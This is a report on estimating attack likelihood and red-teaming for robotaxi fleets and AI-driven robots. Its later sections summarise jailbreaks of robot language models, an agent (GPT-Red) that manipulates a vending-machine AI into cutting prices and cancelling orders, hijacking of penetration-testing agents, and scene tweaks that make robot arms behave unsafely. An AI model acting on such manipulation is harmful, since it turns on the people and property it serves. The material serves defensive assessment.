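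A fleet that relies on one cloud server for perception would have a particularly serious shared weakness, because a delay in the server's commands could affect every car the fleet has on the road. Al Islam and El-Wakeel (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems*, built a small robot car that sends its camera images to a server and receives driving commands. When they altered the images slightly, the share of objects that the server's model detected fell from 68% to 15%. In separate driving tests, they delayed the commands by 250 milliseconds, and the car left its lane and failed to stop at stop signs. They used only one car and did not measure how it drove with the altered images.

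For a fleet, an assessor should therefore make separate estimates of the harm from one affected car and the harm from many affected at once. The second estimate will be rougher, because stopping a thousand robotaxis in a real city as a test would be unsafe. Simulations of rush-hour traffic and records of past outages can help refine it.

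## Estimating whether anyone will attempt an attack

Tests and simulations give an operator some idea of how often an attack works and how much harm it does, but little idea of how likely anyone is to attempt it. Much of the best work on estimating that likelihood comes from research on terrorism, because the US government began including attack probabilities in its risk formulas after 2001 and outside reviewers examined the results.

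### Why an attempt differs from a failure

Engineers can estimate the failure rate of a brake sensor by running 1,000 sensors until some of them fail. The likelihood of an attack is harder to estimate because attackers can adapt to safeguards and choose when to act. For example, if a vehicle has a spare brake sensor, an attacker might wait for a wet night when the spare is out of order.

Natural hazards are harder to test but still leave records. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) rates the department's models for earthquakes, floods and hurricanes as close to the state of the art. A river may have only 50 to 100 years of measurements, but hydrologists can extend them with traces that older floods left in the landscape. Even in these mature fields, it is not unusual for an estimate to carry an uncertainty that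 could make it wrong by a factor of three to ten.

Analysts of deliberate attacks have much less data. Past cases are few and depend heavily on their circumstances, and a new technique has no past cases. Attackers also watch what defenders do, so their behaviour can change before anyone has enough data to estimate it.

The US Department of Homeland Security calculated risk by multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence, which correspond to the probability of an attempt, its chance of success and the resulting harm. The National Research Council accepted the three factors as a way to organise the problem but concluded that multiplying them was not adequate for terrorism, because they are not independent. Attackers look for targets where success is likely and the harm would be great, so protecting one target changes the probability of an attempt there and elsewhere.

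Suppose a robotaxi company has two depots. Each has a 10% chance of an attempted attack in a year, half of all attempts succeed, and each successful attack costs $1 million. The total risk is 2 × 0.1 × 0.5 × $1 million, or $100,000 a year. The company then secures the first depot so well that only 5% of attempts there would succeed. If the attempt probabilities stay the same, the total falls to $55,000 a year ($5,000 + $50,000). But if the first depot's would-be attackers switch to the second, the second's attempt probability doubles to 20% and the total is still $100,000. If they give up instead, the total is $50,000. To know which figure is right, the company has to estimate how attackers will respond to the new security, as well as how often their attempts would succeed.

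The council acknowledges that analysts can, in principle, estimate how each factor depends on the others and still multiply the factors. But this is difficult because every new defence changes those dependencies.

Some attacks are attempted often enough that past counts can be used to estimate future attempts. If people block a company's cars 30 times a month, that count is a decent estimate for next month, provided that nothing important changes. But past counts are a poor guide to new methods. An operator that relied on them would have had no reason to expect activists to put traffic cones on its cars' bonnets before this was first done in San Francisco.

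Where there are no counts of attacks, an assessor can at least record how far an attack has developed. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) proposes four levels, from theoretical research unrelated to driving up to a weakness that someone has exploited in practice. This is a sensible way to sort known attacks, since a published method with a working demonstration is easier to copy than a theoretical result. It is less useful for forecasting, because an attack can go from the lowest level to the highest within hours, and the scale doesn't cover attacks that nobody has thought of.

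### When attackers can see the forecast

A forecast of an attack can change what the attacker does. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, give an example in which experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who learns the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender has probably prepared for them, and the bottom two, because the experts may have ranked them low for rarely working. The attacker chooses the third, so the two attacks ranked most likely now have a probability of zero, however carefully the experts reasoned.

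If an attacker has no idea which attack will work and tries whichever one the defender's analysis rates most likely to succeed, the top-ranked attack will be the one attempted. This would happen with any ranking, so a random one would predict the attempt just as accurately.

Both examples are artificial, because car companies don't publish their threat analyses and few attackers would follow such rigid rules. But even without the analysis, an attacker can learn some of what a company is worried about from recall notices, research papers and visible changes to its cars.

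Brown and Cox also show that the chance of success depends on the attacker's patience. Suppose the chance that an attack on a car's lidar works varies from day to day with the weather and traffic, and every value between 0 and 100% is equally common. A tester who picks days at random will measure a success rate of 50%. An attacker who waits for a day with at least a 90% chance will succeed 95% of the time, after an average wait of about ten days. One who accepts any day with at least a 50% chance will succeed 75% of the time, after an average wait of two days. The measured rate therefore applies to attackers who choose days as the tester did, and most attackers have more reason than a tester to wait for a good day.

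### Attackers who do research first

Keeping the forecast secret doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can gather information themselves. In Brown and Cox's main example, an attacker has the resources for only one of two attacks. Both sides know that attack A has a 30% chance of working and attack B a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, which cuts its death toll to 100,000, or protect lightly against both, which cuts either toll to 200,000.

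The attacker wants only to succeed, so B looks like the obvious choice. A conventional analyst would give B an attempt probability of 1 and recommend spending the whole budget on B.

But suppose the attacker can investigate B beforehand and find out for certain whether it will work. There is a 60% chance that the answer is yes, and then the attacker uses B and succeeds. There is a 40% chance that the answer is no, and then the attacker tries A, which works 30% of the time. The expected number of lives saved is:

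heavy protection against B = 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000

light protection against both = 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

Splitting the budget saves 36,000 more lives, even though the estimates of how well each attack works are unchanged. The conventional analyst wrongly predicted the attacker's choice from what the defender knows now, but the attacker will choose later and know more.

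The result depends on how much the research reveals. If the attacker could learn only that B's chance was 40% or 80%, and A's was 25% or 35%, B would be the better choice whatever the attacker learned, so protecting B heavily would be right.

This kind of research is easy to do on a car that anyone can rent. Someone who had tested stickers for traffic signs in an empty car park would use only the successful ones on public roads.

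Past data can mislead a defender for a similar reason. Brown and Cox invent a history of 2,111 attacks, some by well-trained attackers and others by ordinary ones:

| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B works about twice as often as A for both groups, but A has the higher overall success rate only because the elite attackers have mostly been using it. A defender who sees only the bottom row will conclude that A is about four times as likely to succeed as B and will protect against A. If that protection made everyone switch to B and the success rates for each group stayed the same, the overall share of successful attacks would rise from 29% to 49%.

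The 91% comes from only 11 attacks, so even someone with the full table should be cautious about it. A robotaxi operator could easily be in the defender's position, because incident logs seldom record how skilled the attacker was.

### The argument for estimating anyway

Brown and Cox were responding to Ezell and colleagues' 2010 defense of probabilistic analysis of terrorism. Ezell and colleagues assumed that "all probabilities are conditional on our current state of knowledge" and saw no fundamental difference between terrorism and engineering in this respect.

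A probability doesn't have to match what the best-informed person knows. If someone tosses a coin, looks at it and covers it up, that person knows the answer, but everyone else can reasonably put the chance of heads at 50% and bet accordingly. An operator also has to decide whether to buy a defence, and deciding not to buy it amounts to treating the attack as too unlikely to justify the cost. It seems better to state that judgement openly so that other people can challenge it.

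In the coin example, the argument can go wrong if the person who looked chooses which bets to offer. Anyone who keeps accepting those bets at even odds will lose money, because they will be offered only bad bets. The 50% estimate was fair until an informed opponent offered a bet on the coin. An attacker who has researched the options is in the same position as the person who looked.

In the two-attack example, the defender might be unsure whether the attacker can investigate B at all. If q is the probability that the attacker can, the expected number of deaths is 60,000 + 120,000q with heavy protection against B and 120,000 + 24,000q with light protection against both. These are equal when q is 62.5%, so the defender should protect B heavily if q is lower and split the budget if it is higher. A single decision-maker can therefore handle the problem with ordinary probabilities, as Ezell and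 colleagues would maintain, but only by asking what the attacker might learn. An expert asked only "how likely is attack B?" may never consider that.

Ezell replied that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have. They are right that analysts can't account for the content of that knowledge. But analysts can still allow for the possibility that it exists, as the calculation with q does, although they will have to guess the value of q.

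The two sides also disagree about how good the experts are. Brown and Cox cite research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which they say found that experts' probabilities for political and military events were slightly less useful than random guesses. They also quote an evaluation of a US military system for predicting crises, which had a target of 80% accuracy. Simple models came close to the target, largely by predicting that whatever had been happening would continue, but they missed every new outbreak of conflict. Similarly, someone who predicted "no attack tomorrow" for a robotaxi fleet every day could have an excellent record and still miss an attack when it came.

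This evidence concerns wars and governments, so a fleet's security staff may still be able to predict how often teenagers will block a car. But the evidence is a good reason to distrust an expert's figure for something that has never happened.

The National Research Council's reviewers found some of the department's figures far too precise. In one demonstration using made-up data, a vulnerability index for part of Chicago rose from 52.48 to 68.78 after security improvements, which the presenters described as a 31.06% decrease in vulnerability. The reviewers pointed out that if the index was accurate only to within 20%, the true values could be 63 before and 55 after, which would mean vulnerability had increased. An assessor who reports the probability of an attempt as "between 1% and 20% a year" will probably mislead fewer people than one who reports it as 4.37%.

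Federal officials responded to doubts about threat estimates by cutting the weight of threat in the score from 0.20 to 0.10 for some grant programmes. This made the rankings less sensitive to wrong assumptions about who would attack, but it also reduced how much an accurate estimate could improve them.

### How quickly an estimate ages

The probability of an attempt also depends on what the attack costs, which can change quickly. An extortionist might expect to make $5,000 by breaking into a company's network. If the break-in requires $20,000 of expert labour, it isn't worth attempting. If software can do the same work for a few hundred dollars, it may be, even though neither the company nor the extortionist's motives have changed.

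Cheaper intrusions would matter for the servers, update systems and remote-operation links behind a fleet. Blinding a lidar or putting tape on a camera would be no easier, and many physical attacks would still require someone to stand beside the road.

Standard methods for estimating cyber risk have trouble with such changes. One well-known method, FAIR, breaks risk into how often threats occur, how vulnerable the target is and how large the losses are. The analyst gives each factor a range of values, and a computer combines them in many random trials. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that FAIR and similar frameworks were designed for human attackers whose characteristics are fairly stable. They do not account for AI systems that carry out attacks by themselves, and they cannot represent rapid changes in what such systems can do. A wider range of values would help a little,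 but only if the analyst has some idea whether the cost is rising or falling.

If a company estimates a 2% probability that someone will attempt an attack, it helps to also record the assumptions behind that figure, such as "an intrusion costs at least $20,000 and needs three specialists". The company then knows to redo the estimate when one of those assumptions stops being true.

### Modelling the attacker's decision

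If attackers choose whether to attack, an analyst can try to model that choice. The traditional tool is game theory, in which each side picks its best move given what the other might do. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) makes two objections to game theory. Its classical form assumes common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs, and knows that the other knows, but attackers usually hide these. It also tends to recommend expensive defences, because it assumes an opponent who calculates perfectly and does the most damage possible.

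Adversarial risk analysis examines an attack only from the defender's point of view. The analyst works through the attacker's decision and uses probabilities to represent what is unknown about the attacker. Banks and colleagues separate three sources of uncertainty: chance, such as whether a jamming device works; the attacker's goals, beliefs and resources; and how the attacker makes decisions, which can range from planning several moves ahead to acting on impulse.

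In an invented example, a company thinks that an extortionist would gain $10,000 by stopping its cars for an evening and would have to spend $4,000 on preparations. The extortionist will attempt the attack if they believe the chance of success is above 40%, because the expected gain then exceeds the cost. The company doesn't know what the extortionist believes, so it treats every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The attempt probability is therefore 60%, the share of those values above 40%.

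Now the company installs a visible defence, and thinks that an extortionist who has seen it would put the chance of success between 0 and 50%. The extortionist would attack only if they put it above 40%, so the attempt probability falls to 20%. If new software later cuts the cost of preparation from $4,000 to $1,000, any estimate above 10% is enough. The attempt probability then rises to 80% with the defence and 90% without it, so the defence now has little deterrent effect.

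In a realistic case, there are too many unknowns to solve by hand. A computer therefore generates thousands of possible attackers, each with different aims and beliefs, and works out the best option for each one:

attempt probability of an attack = simulated attackers who choose it / all simulated attackers

The company then repeats the simulation for each defence it could buy, and picks the one with the best expected result for itself.

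*A Cybersecurity Risk Analysis Framework for Systems with Artificial Intelligence Components* (Camacho, Couce-Vieira and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to a company that rents out self-driving cars. The paper divides the driving system into perception, location and decision-making. An attacker can enter through perception or location and may then reach decision-making.

The researchers modelled two deliberate attackers. A terrorist group wants notoriety, which the researchers measure by financial damage and deaths, counting each death as €6 million. A criminal gang wants customer records worth about €100 each. Both also prefer not to be caught. The terrorist group can use adversarial attacks on machine learning or jam wireless signals, while the gang can use only adversarial attacks. Either attacker can target this company or one of two rivals. The researchers simulated each attacker's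 choice 10,000 times for each set of defences. They also included denial-of-service and supply-chain attacks, which they treated as random events.

The company has €3,400 to spend and must by law have at least basic insurance. It can also buy better insurance, a firewall, a module that protects the machine learning, and a package that manages software patches and detects intruders. Of 16 combinations, 12 are within the rules and the budget. The best one is basic insurance, the machine-learning module and the patching package, which together cost €2,300.

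In 95% of simulated years, the company's losses stay below €1.32 million with basic insurance alone and below €59,520 with the best combination, which is more than 95% lower. The best combination's expected loss is €22,835, about half that of the next-best combination.

The model is good for comparing defences that would influence an attacker's choice of target, which is not possible with a fixed attempt probability. But the large reduction depends on some doubtful inputs. The table shows the source of the average number of potential attacks per year.

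| Type of attack or attacker | Potential attacks a year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 32 | US transport organisations reported as victims in 2022 |
| Supply chain | 2.75 | Reported accidents with one brand's driver-assistance system |
| Terrorist group | 4 | Expert judgement |
| Criminal gang | 3 | Expert judgement |

The first figure seems much too high, because the model takes a count of victims across a whole country's transport sector and uses it as the number of attacks on one company. With no added defence, about nine in ten of these attacks get through, at an average financial cost of €21,000. That alone comes to about €600,000 a year. The second figure uses accidents as a stand-in for attacks, on the assumption that an attacker could exploit the same flaws at a similar rate.

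The defences also look unrealistically effective. The terrorist group's adversarial attacks on perception get through 96% of the time on average without the €300 machine-learning module, and 2.5% of the time with it. In practice, attackers have adapted to new defences, such as lidar sensors that fingerprint their own pulses. Camacho and colleagues found that the same combination stayed best when they varied how much the company dislikes risk, but it would be more useful to know what happens when the attack rates and the strength of the defences change.

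The model also doesn't estimate whether the terrorist group will attack anyone. Experts supplied the rate of four potential attacks a year, and the simulation determines their targets. When an attacker chooses a rival company, the model records no loss. That is correct for the company's own accounts, but a city regulator would want to know whether the defences had prevented an attack or only diverted it to another company's cars.

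The results of such models can depend heavily on the attacker's attitude to risk. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) describes a simulated game in which guards protect ten wildlife sites. An attacker who is indifferent to risk always picks the same site, so that site's attack probability is 1. When only the attacker's attitude to risk was changed, the highest attack probability for any site fell to between 0.175 and 0.472, depending on the new attitude and on how the guards could schedule their patrols. A defender will rarely know a poacher's attitude to risk, let alone that of someone who may never have attacked before.

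Adversarial risk analysis can be useful even when the defender is uncertain about the attacker. *Adversarial Graph Traversal* (2026) tests it on a convoy choosing a route through a city during an insurgency. The convoy doesn't know what type of opponent it faces, so it starts with a probability for each type and updates these probabilities as it travels. It did better in simulations when it used adversarial risk analysis. This is evidence that modelling an opponent can help when the real opponent resembles one of the types in the model.

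Simulated attackers can choose only from the listed options, so they will never choose an attack that nobody has imagined. Camacho and colleagues add one to the count for every entry point so that none has a probability of zero, but this works only for entry points already on the list. An analyst could add an option called "something else", but would have to guess its cost, its chance of success and its value to the attacker, and the resulting probability would be no better than those guesses.

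### Choosing a defence without one probability

When a defender can't settle on one set of attempt probabilities, Brown and Cox recommend using every set consistent with what the defender knows. They call this collection an uncertainty set. In this method, known as robust optimisation, the defender calculates the expected loss from each defence under every set of probabilities, then chooses the defence whose largest expected loss is smallest.

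In the two-attack example, the probabilities depend on what the attacker can investigate. With no useful research, the attacker always chooses B. With research on B alone, the probabilities are 40% for A and 60% for B. If the attacker can investigate both and prefers A when both would work, they are 30% for A and 42% for B, with a 28% chance of no attack because neither would succeed. These are the expected deaths for each defence:

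| Defence | No useful research | Research on B | Research on both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy protection against A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 | 612,000 |
| Heavy protection against B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 | 342,000 |
| Light protection against both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

The robust choice is to protect lightly against both. If the attacker has done no research, this loses 60,000 more lives than protecting B heavily would, but it avoids the much worse result in the fourth column.

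Brown and Cox's claim that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can investigate both options is true of the chance of an attack but not of expected deaths. The chance of an attack falls from 100% to 72%, because an attacker who finds that neither option will work stays at home. But without any defence, expected deaths would be 720,000 if the attacker investigated both options, compared with 600,000 if the attacker did no research, because a well-informed attacker attacks only when the attempt will succeed. A company that sees fewer attempts on its cars should therefore check whether the remaining ones are succeeding more often.

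A related method does not use attempt probabilities. In 2008 the National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* criticised an earlier government model for treating terrorists' decisions as random events. In one alternative it describes, the defender first chooses investments that the attacker can see, the attacker then picks the most damaging attack still available, and the defender limits the damage with whatever is already in place. A computer searches for the investments that minimise the damage from the attacker's best option.

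The reviewers call this method very conservative and regard that as good management, which it may be for a bioterrorism programme. But a robotaxi company that planned for the worst conceivable attacker might spend its whole budget on preventing a state-sponsored takeover of its update server and have nothing left to deal with people who block its cars every weekend. Robust optimisation has the same weakness if the uncertainty set is too wide. When every attack could have any probability from 0 to 100%, the most harmful one determines the decision, even if nobody has a reason to carry it out. The method therefore needs less expert judgement, but somebody still has to judge which probabilities are credible.

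Neither method accounts for an attack that is missing from the list. Suppose the attacker knows of a third attack, C, that the defender doesn't, and that it would also kill a million people and has a 90% chance of working. An attacker who does no further research will choose C, and the expected number of deaths is 900,000 whichever defence the defender has bought. The worst-case column is correct for A and B, but a defender who relied on its figure of 144,000 would greatly underestimate the risk.

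The method could still help if the defender listed effects instead of techniques. A company might not know how someone could stop all its cars at once, but it can include "all cars stop" as a possible event and compare defences that would limit the harm.

### The probability at which a defence pays for itself

Often the decision requires only a rough idea of the probability. Suppose a defence costs $2 million a year and would avert 80% of a $100 million loss. It saves $80 million if the attack happens, so it pays for itself on average when the annual probability is above:

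break-even probability = cost / (share of loss averted × loss) = $2 million / (0.8 × $100 million) = 2.5%

This is the probability of an attack that would have succeeded without the defence. If only half of attempts would succeed, the probability of an attempt must be above 5%.

Experts who disagree about the probability of an attack may still agree on whether it is above 2.5%. If their estimates range from 10% to 40%, the company should buy the defence without spending more time on the exact figure. If they range from 0.01% to 0.5%, it should spend the money elsewhere. If they range from 1% to 10%, the company needs to find out which side of 2.5% the probability is on. This calculation gives every dollar of loss equal weight, so a company that would go bankrupt after a $100 million loss might reasonably buy the defence at a lower probability.

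The break-even probability is only as accurate as the other inputs. If the loss would be $20 million instead of $100 million, the break-even probability rises to 12.5%. If half of the attackers would respond to the defence by switching to an equally harmful attack, the defence averts only 40% of the expected loss, and the break-even probability doubles to 5%.

The company doesn't know how much an attack that nobody has imagined would cost, or how much of that loss a particular defence would avert. A filter that blocks one type of false lidar return might do nothing against it. The break-even calculation works better for measures that limit harm whatever its cause. Suppose an event that stops a company's whole fleet would cost $100 million, and the company could halve that loss, whatever the cause, by spending $2 million a year. The break-even probability is $2 million / (0.5 × $100 million),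 or 4% a year.

That 4% covers every cause of a fleet-wide stoppage, including attacks on the list, attacks missing from it, faulty updates and power cuts, so the company no longer has to estimate the chance of one unknown attack. It can start with its own record of accidental outages and those of similar companies. If accidents alone have a 5% chance of stopping the fleet in a year, the measure is worth its cost even if nobody ever attacks.

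The National Research Council notes that people deal with earthquakes in much this way. Scientists can't predict when one will strike, so cities put more effort into stronger buildings and faster recovery. Brown and Cox likewise want governments to spend less time guessing where terrorists will attack and more time making infrastructure able to withstand or recover from disruption. Unlike an earthquake, however, an attacker may deliberately disable the recovery system before stopping the fleet, so a company that assumes the system will avert half the loss should test that assumption by having someone try to prevent the recovery.

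## Searching for new attacks by red-teaming

A company can also pay people to look for attacks that its threat model missed. In red-teaming, people or programs on the defender's side make an organised attempt to attack the system and report how they did it. Desk exercises, such as reversing the designers' assumptions, produce ideas for attacks. A red team also tests its ideas on the machine, where some fail and others do more damage than expected.

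Many security tests repeat known attacks to check that the defences still work. A team that works through a threat model this way is unlikely to discover attacks missing from it, so searching for them needs a different plan.

### Planning the exercise

The company first tells the red team which losses to try to cause on a test site. For a robotaxi fleet, these might be trapping a passenger for ten minutes, blocking the exit of a fire station or making a car cross a junction without stopping. This lets the team choose the method of attack, which it could not do if it were told to "test the cameras against stickers".

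The team also needs a level of access and a budget. A team with public information and €2,000 has roughly the resources of a group of pranksters, so its successes show roughly what pranksters could do. A team with source code and design documents will probably find more attacks per week, because it doesn't spend months learning what a patient attacker could learn eventually. A company that can afford both should report their results separately. Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Automotive Returns to Tokyo with Expanded Chargers and More* (2025) describes a similar division for fast chargers at Pwn2Own Automotive, an annual car-hacking contest. In field mode, the charger's door stays closed and contestants can use only the charging connector, the contactless-card reader or the touch screen. In lab mode, the door is open and they can also reach the ports inside.

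A team's mix of skills largely determines which attacks it will think of. A specialist in sensor physics will consider what happens to light before it reaches the lens, and a software engineer will look at the messages between programs. Someone who knows machine learning can guess which inputs a model handles badly. A courier, taxi driver or wheelchair user can add knowledge of the street. These people also need to work together. Surve and colleagues found that only a few papers on humanoid robots examined attacks that crossed from one subsystem to another, and that researchers usually tested sensor defences against one type of attack at a time.

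Team members should be free to look for attacks outside the threat model, and it helps if some of them haven't seen it. Team members can write down their ideas separately, before a confident colleague steers the discussion, then compare them with the threat model. The company can also pay a higher bonus for an attack that the threat model doesn't contain.

Finally, the team needs rules for when to stop. Some rules protect people, such as ending a test on a closed track as soon as a bystander enters or the person holding the emergency stop loses sight of the car. Others fix the amount of effort in advance, say 400 hours of work. Without such a limit, a manager can end the search when the results become embarrassing, or extend it until the team finds something. The team should normally continue after its first success, because the easiest attack to find may not be the most harmful.

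AI agents need firmer limits. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (2026) points out that such an agent takes in material from the systems it attacks, so somebody who controls one of those systems could hijack the agent and turn it on an unintended target. Network equipment that the agent can't change should therefore block every address the agent isn't allowed to attack, because telling it which addresses are allowed isn't enough.

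### Choosing who or what does the searching

The main ways to search have different blind spots:

| Method | Tends to find | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended human team | Attacks that combine several parts of the system or exploit how people behave | Rare combinations that take thousands of trials |
| Public contest | Serious software flaws in named products | Anything the rules exclude |
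| Bug bounty | Flaws that outsiders come across at any time of year | Attacks that need costly equipment, and anything the programme doesn't pay for |
| Automated search in simulation | Unlucky arrangements of objects, light and camera angles | Anything the simulator doesn't represent |
| AI agent | Many variations of attacks on software and language models | Attacks that someone has to try out in the street |

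Much of the evidence on manual and automated red-teaming comes from attacks on language models. *Gandalf the Red* (2025), which describes a public game in which players try to extract a password from a model, calls manual red-teaming laborious and says that automated attacks lack diversity. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that only 3–5% of users in a set of challenges automated their attacks, but that they succeeded 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for manual attackers. Users who can automate attacks may be better attackers anyway, so automation may not explain the whole difference. The paper favours combining human and automated work, although users who only automated did better (76.9%) than those who mixed the two (63.1%). A high success rate on predefined challenges also doesn't show that a method can find a new kind of attack.

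*The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) described people as often the most effective attackers. Nine months later, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) presented an OpenAI agent that beat human red-teamers in scenarios from a contest. The agent learned by attacking models that were learning to resist it. After practising in simulation, it also manipulated a real AI agent that runs a vending machine into cutting a price and cancelling another customer's order.

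GPT-Red generates the content of an attack, but its training tasks specified where the attack would go, such as one search result or one file. An assessor still needs someone to suggest unexpected channels. Wallace and colleagues say that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses. In early experiments with one defending model, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against several defenders with different strengths produced more variety. An agent that is trained against a single robot could likewise keep finding the same weakness.

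*TreeTeaming* (2026) argues that automated tools with a fixed set of strategies can't discover new ones. Its tool has a language model propose and develop strategies during the search, and the results were more diverse than all the published sets combined. This is encouraging, but the targets were models that answer questions about images, and testing an attack on a moving vehicle takes much longer.

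### Three years of Pwn2Own Automotive

Pwn2Own Automotive is the best-documented public search for flaws in car technology. Contestants prepare attacks in advance, then demonstrate them in Tokyo, within a time limit, on products the organisers have named. A zero-day is a flaw that the manufacturer has no fix for because it didn't know the flaw existed. The totals come from *Pwn2Own Automotive 2024*, *Pwn2Own Automotive 2025* and *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026*, by Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which runs the contest.

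| Year | Target categories | Zero-days | Prizes paid | Average per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4 | 49 | $1,323,750 | $27,000 |
| 2025 | 4 | 49 | $886,250 | $18,100 |
| 2026 | 6 | 76 | $1,047,000 | $13,800 |

The first contest covered Tesla systems, infotainment units, chargers and operating systems, according to Zero Day Initiative's *Revealing the Targets and Rules for the First Pwn2Own Automotive*. The winning team, Synacktiv, broke into Tesla's modem and infotainment system and won $450,000 in total, Security Affairs reported. In 2026 the organisers gave fast chargers their own category and added a test tool for the protocol that chargers use to communicate with central systems.

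The targets changed, so the rise to 76 flaws doesn't show that cars became less secure. The falling average doesn't show that flaws became easier to find either, because prizes vary by target and only the first team to demonstrate an attack in a category receives the full amount. SecurityWeek's *Over $3 Million in Prizes Offered at Pwn2Own Automotive 2026* puts the money on offer at about three times what the contestants won. An unclaimed prize may mean that a target is hard to attack or that nobody thought the attempt was worth the effort.

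The daily totals in 2026 are just as easy to misread. Childs reports 37 flaws on the first day and 29 on the second, which leaves 10 for the third. This drop doesn't necessarily mean that the contestants were running out of flaws, because there were 30 entries on the first day and Childs lists only 13 on the last. Seven of those 13 relied at least partly on a flaw that somebody had already used or reported. A random draw decides the order, so a team with a late slot is more likely to find that a rival has used its flaw first.

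For an assessor of autonomous systems, the contest's largest gap is that none of its six categories in 2026 covers fooling a sensor, confusing a planner or obstructing a car. The Tesla target is a set of components on a bench rather than a car on a street. The rules for fast chargers also exclude attacks that assume the attacker controls outside infrastructure. These limits make the contest fair and practical to run, but a robotaxi operator can learn almost nothing from 76 flaws in chargers and car electronics about attacks that use tape, printed signs or crowds.

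Bug bounties, in which a company or an intermediary pays outsiders who report flaws, have a similar bias but no closing date. VicOne's *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026 Gears Up* describes the Zero Day Initiative as the world's largest bounty programme that isn't tied to one manufacturer. After the 2025 Pwn2Own Automotive contest, manufacturers had 90 days to fix the flaws before the Zero Day Initiative published them, according to Security Affairs' *Participants in the Pwn2Own Automotive 2025 earned $886,250*. A bounty can draw on far more people than any company employs. However, the company normally hears only from those who succeed, so it can't tell whether a year with few reports reflects good security or a lack of interest. A robotaxi operator could widen the search by paying for reports of strange behaviour by its vehicles in the street, including from people with no technical training, as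 long as it doesn't reward them for testing their ideas in traffic.

### Red-teaming robots that run on AI models

Some red teams try to jailbreak the language model that controls a robot. Such attacks have already worked on wheeled and four-legged robots. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) describes RoboPAIR, a program that automates the search for jailbreaks, and POEX, which also requires that the robot have the skills to carry out the resulting plan. A model may comply with a request that its robot can't carry out, so counting every failure to refuse as a physical success overstates the risk.

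Benchmarks make such attacks easier to compare, but they leave much of the machine untested. *RoboJailBench* (2026) uses English prompts and artificially generated images, and includes only one dataset on self-driving cars. It did not operate physical robots to produce harmful actions, which was a sensible precaution but means the results concern decisions rather than injuries. *RedPhys* (2026) tried 12 attacks and three defences on 13 models that interpret physical scenes. None of the defences gave general protection, and neither did larger models or extra training in physical reasoning.

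Other researchers change the scene instead of the instruction. They target vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In *RedVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how a robot's normal movements could become dangerous when a hazardous or fragile object was nearby. Their program tracks the robot during a task, places one of these objects near the path of its arm, and adjusts the object's position after each run until the robot does something unsafe. This took ten adjustments or fewer in 64.9% to 95.5% of trials, depending on the model.

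More capable models were easier to attack. OpenVLA completed 76.5% of ordinary tasks and behaved unsafely in 64.9% of trials with the added object, while an improved version completed 97.1% of tasks and behaved unsafely in 90.5% of trials. A likely reason is that a more competent robot reaches the right area more reliably and so meets the hazard there. The team confirmed the problem on real robot arms. In more than 80% of trials, with ten trials per task, the arms picked up a knife lying on the target object or knocked over cups in their way.

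Simulated searches of this kind find failures that random testing misses. *FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle et al., 2026) used the results of earlier runs to predict which scenes would cause failures next. One model's success rate fell from 64.4% in ordinary tests to 34.7% in the scenes the program chose. A customer would experience something closer to 64.4% if the test scenes resemble the customer's home, but an attacker who can arrange the scene could bring the rate closer to 34.7%.

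The search can find only attacks that its settings can represent. In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) vary 25 numbers that describe the positions of objects, the camera and the light, as well as colours and reflections. Their program looks for scenes that are difficult and different from one another, as measured by the activity inside the robot's model. It could discover that a lamp in a certain place blinds the camera, but it could not discover the effect of a printed instruction or a person grabbing the arm, because none of the 25 numbers represents either.

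The scoring rule can also hide attacks. Zhao and colleagues run each scene four times and score it zero if the robot fails every time, because they need some successful runs to retrain the robot. A scene in which the robot fails 90% of the time therefore has a 0.9⁴, or about 66%, chance of scoring zero. The rule is reasonable for training, but an assessor who reused the program to look for attacks would usually discard the scenes most useful to an attacker.

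### Testing a defence on attacks it hasn't met

Researchers imitate an unanticipated attack by building a defence against some types of attack and testing it on others they held back. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) set out this kind of test for image classifiers in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*.

They used adversarial training, in which a model practises on attacked images until it labels them correctly. The attack in training could change every pixel slightly. The six held-back attacks altered images in other ways, such as warping them, adding artificial fog or snow, or changing how the file stores them. For each attack, the researchers compared the model with ones that had trained against that very attack:

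score = 100 × model's total accuracy at six attack strengths / best total accuracy of specially trained models

A score of 100 means the model performs as well against the attack as it would if its designers had known about it. The table shows the effect of increasing the maximum change that the training attack could make to a pixel.

| Largest change in training | Score, known attack | Average score, held-back attacks | Accuracy on unaltered images |
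|---|---|---|---|
| No attack training | 7.3 | 14.0 | 86.7% |
| 4 | 72.1 | 42.3 | 83.9% |
| 8 | 82.6 | 42.2 | 79.8% |
| 16 | 89.1 | 37.5 | 74.5% |
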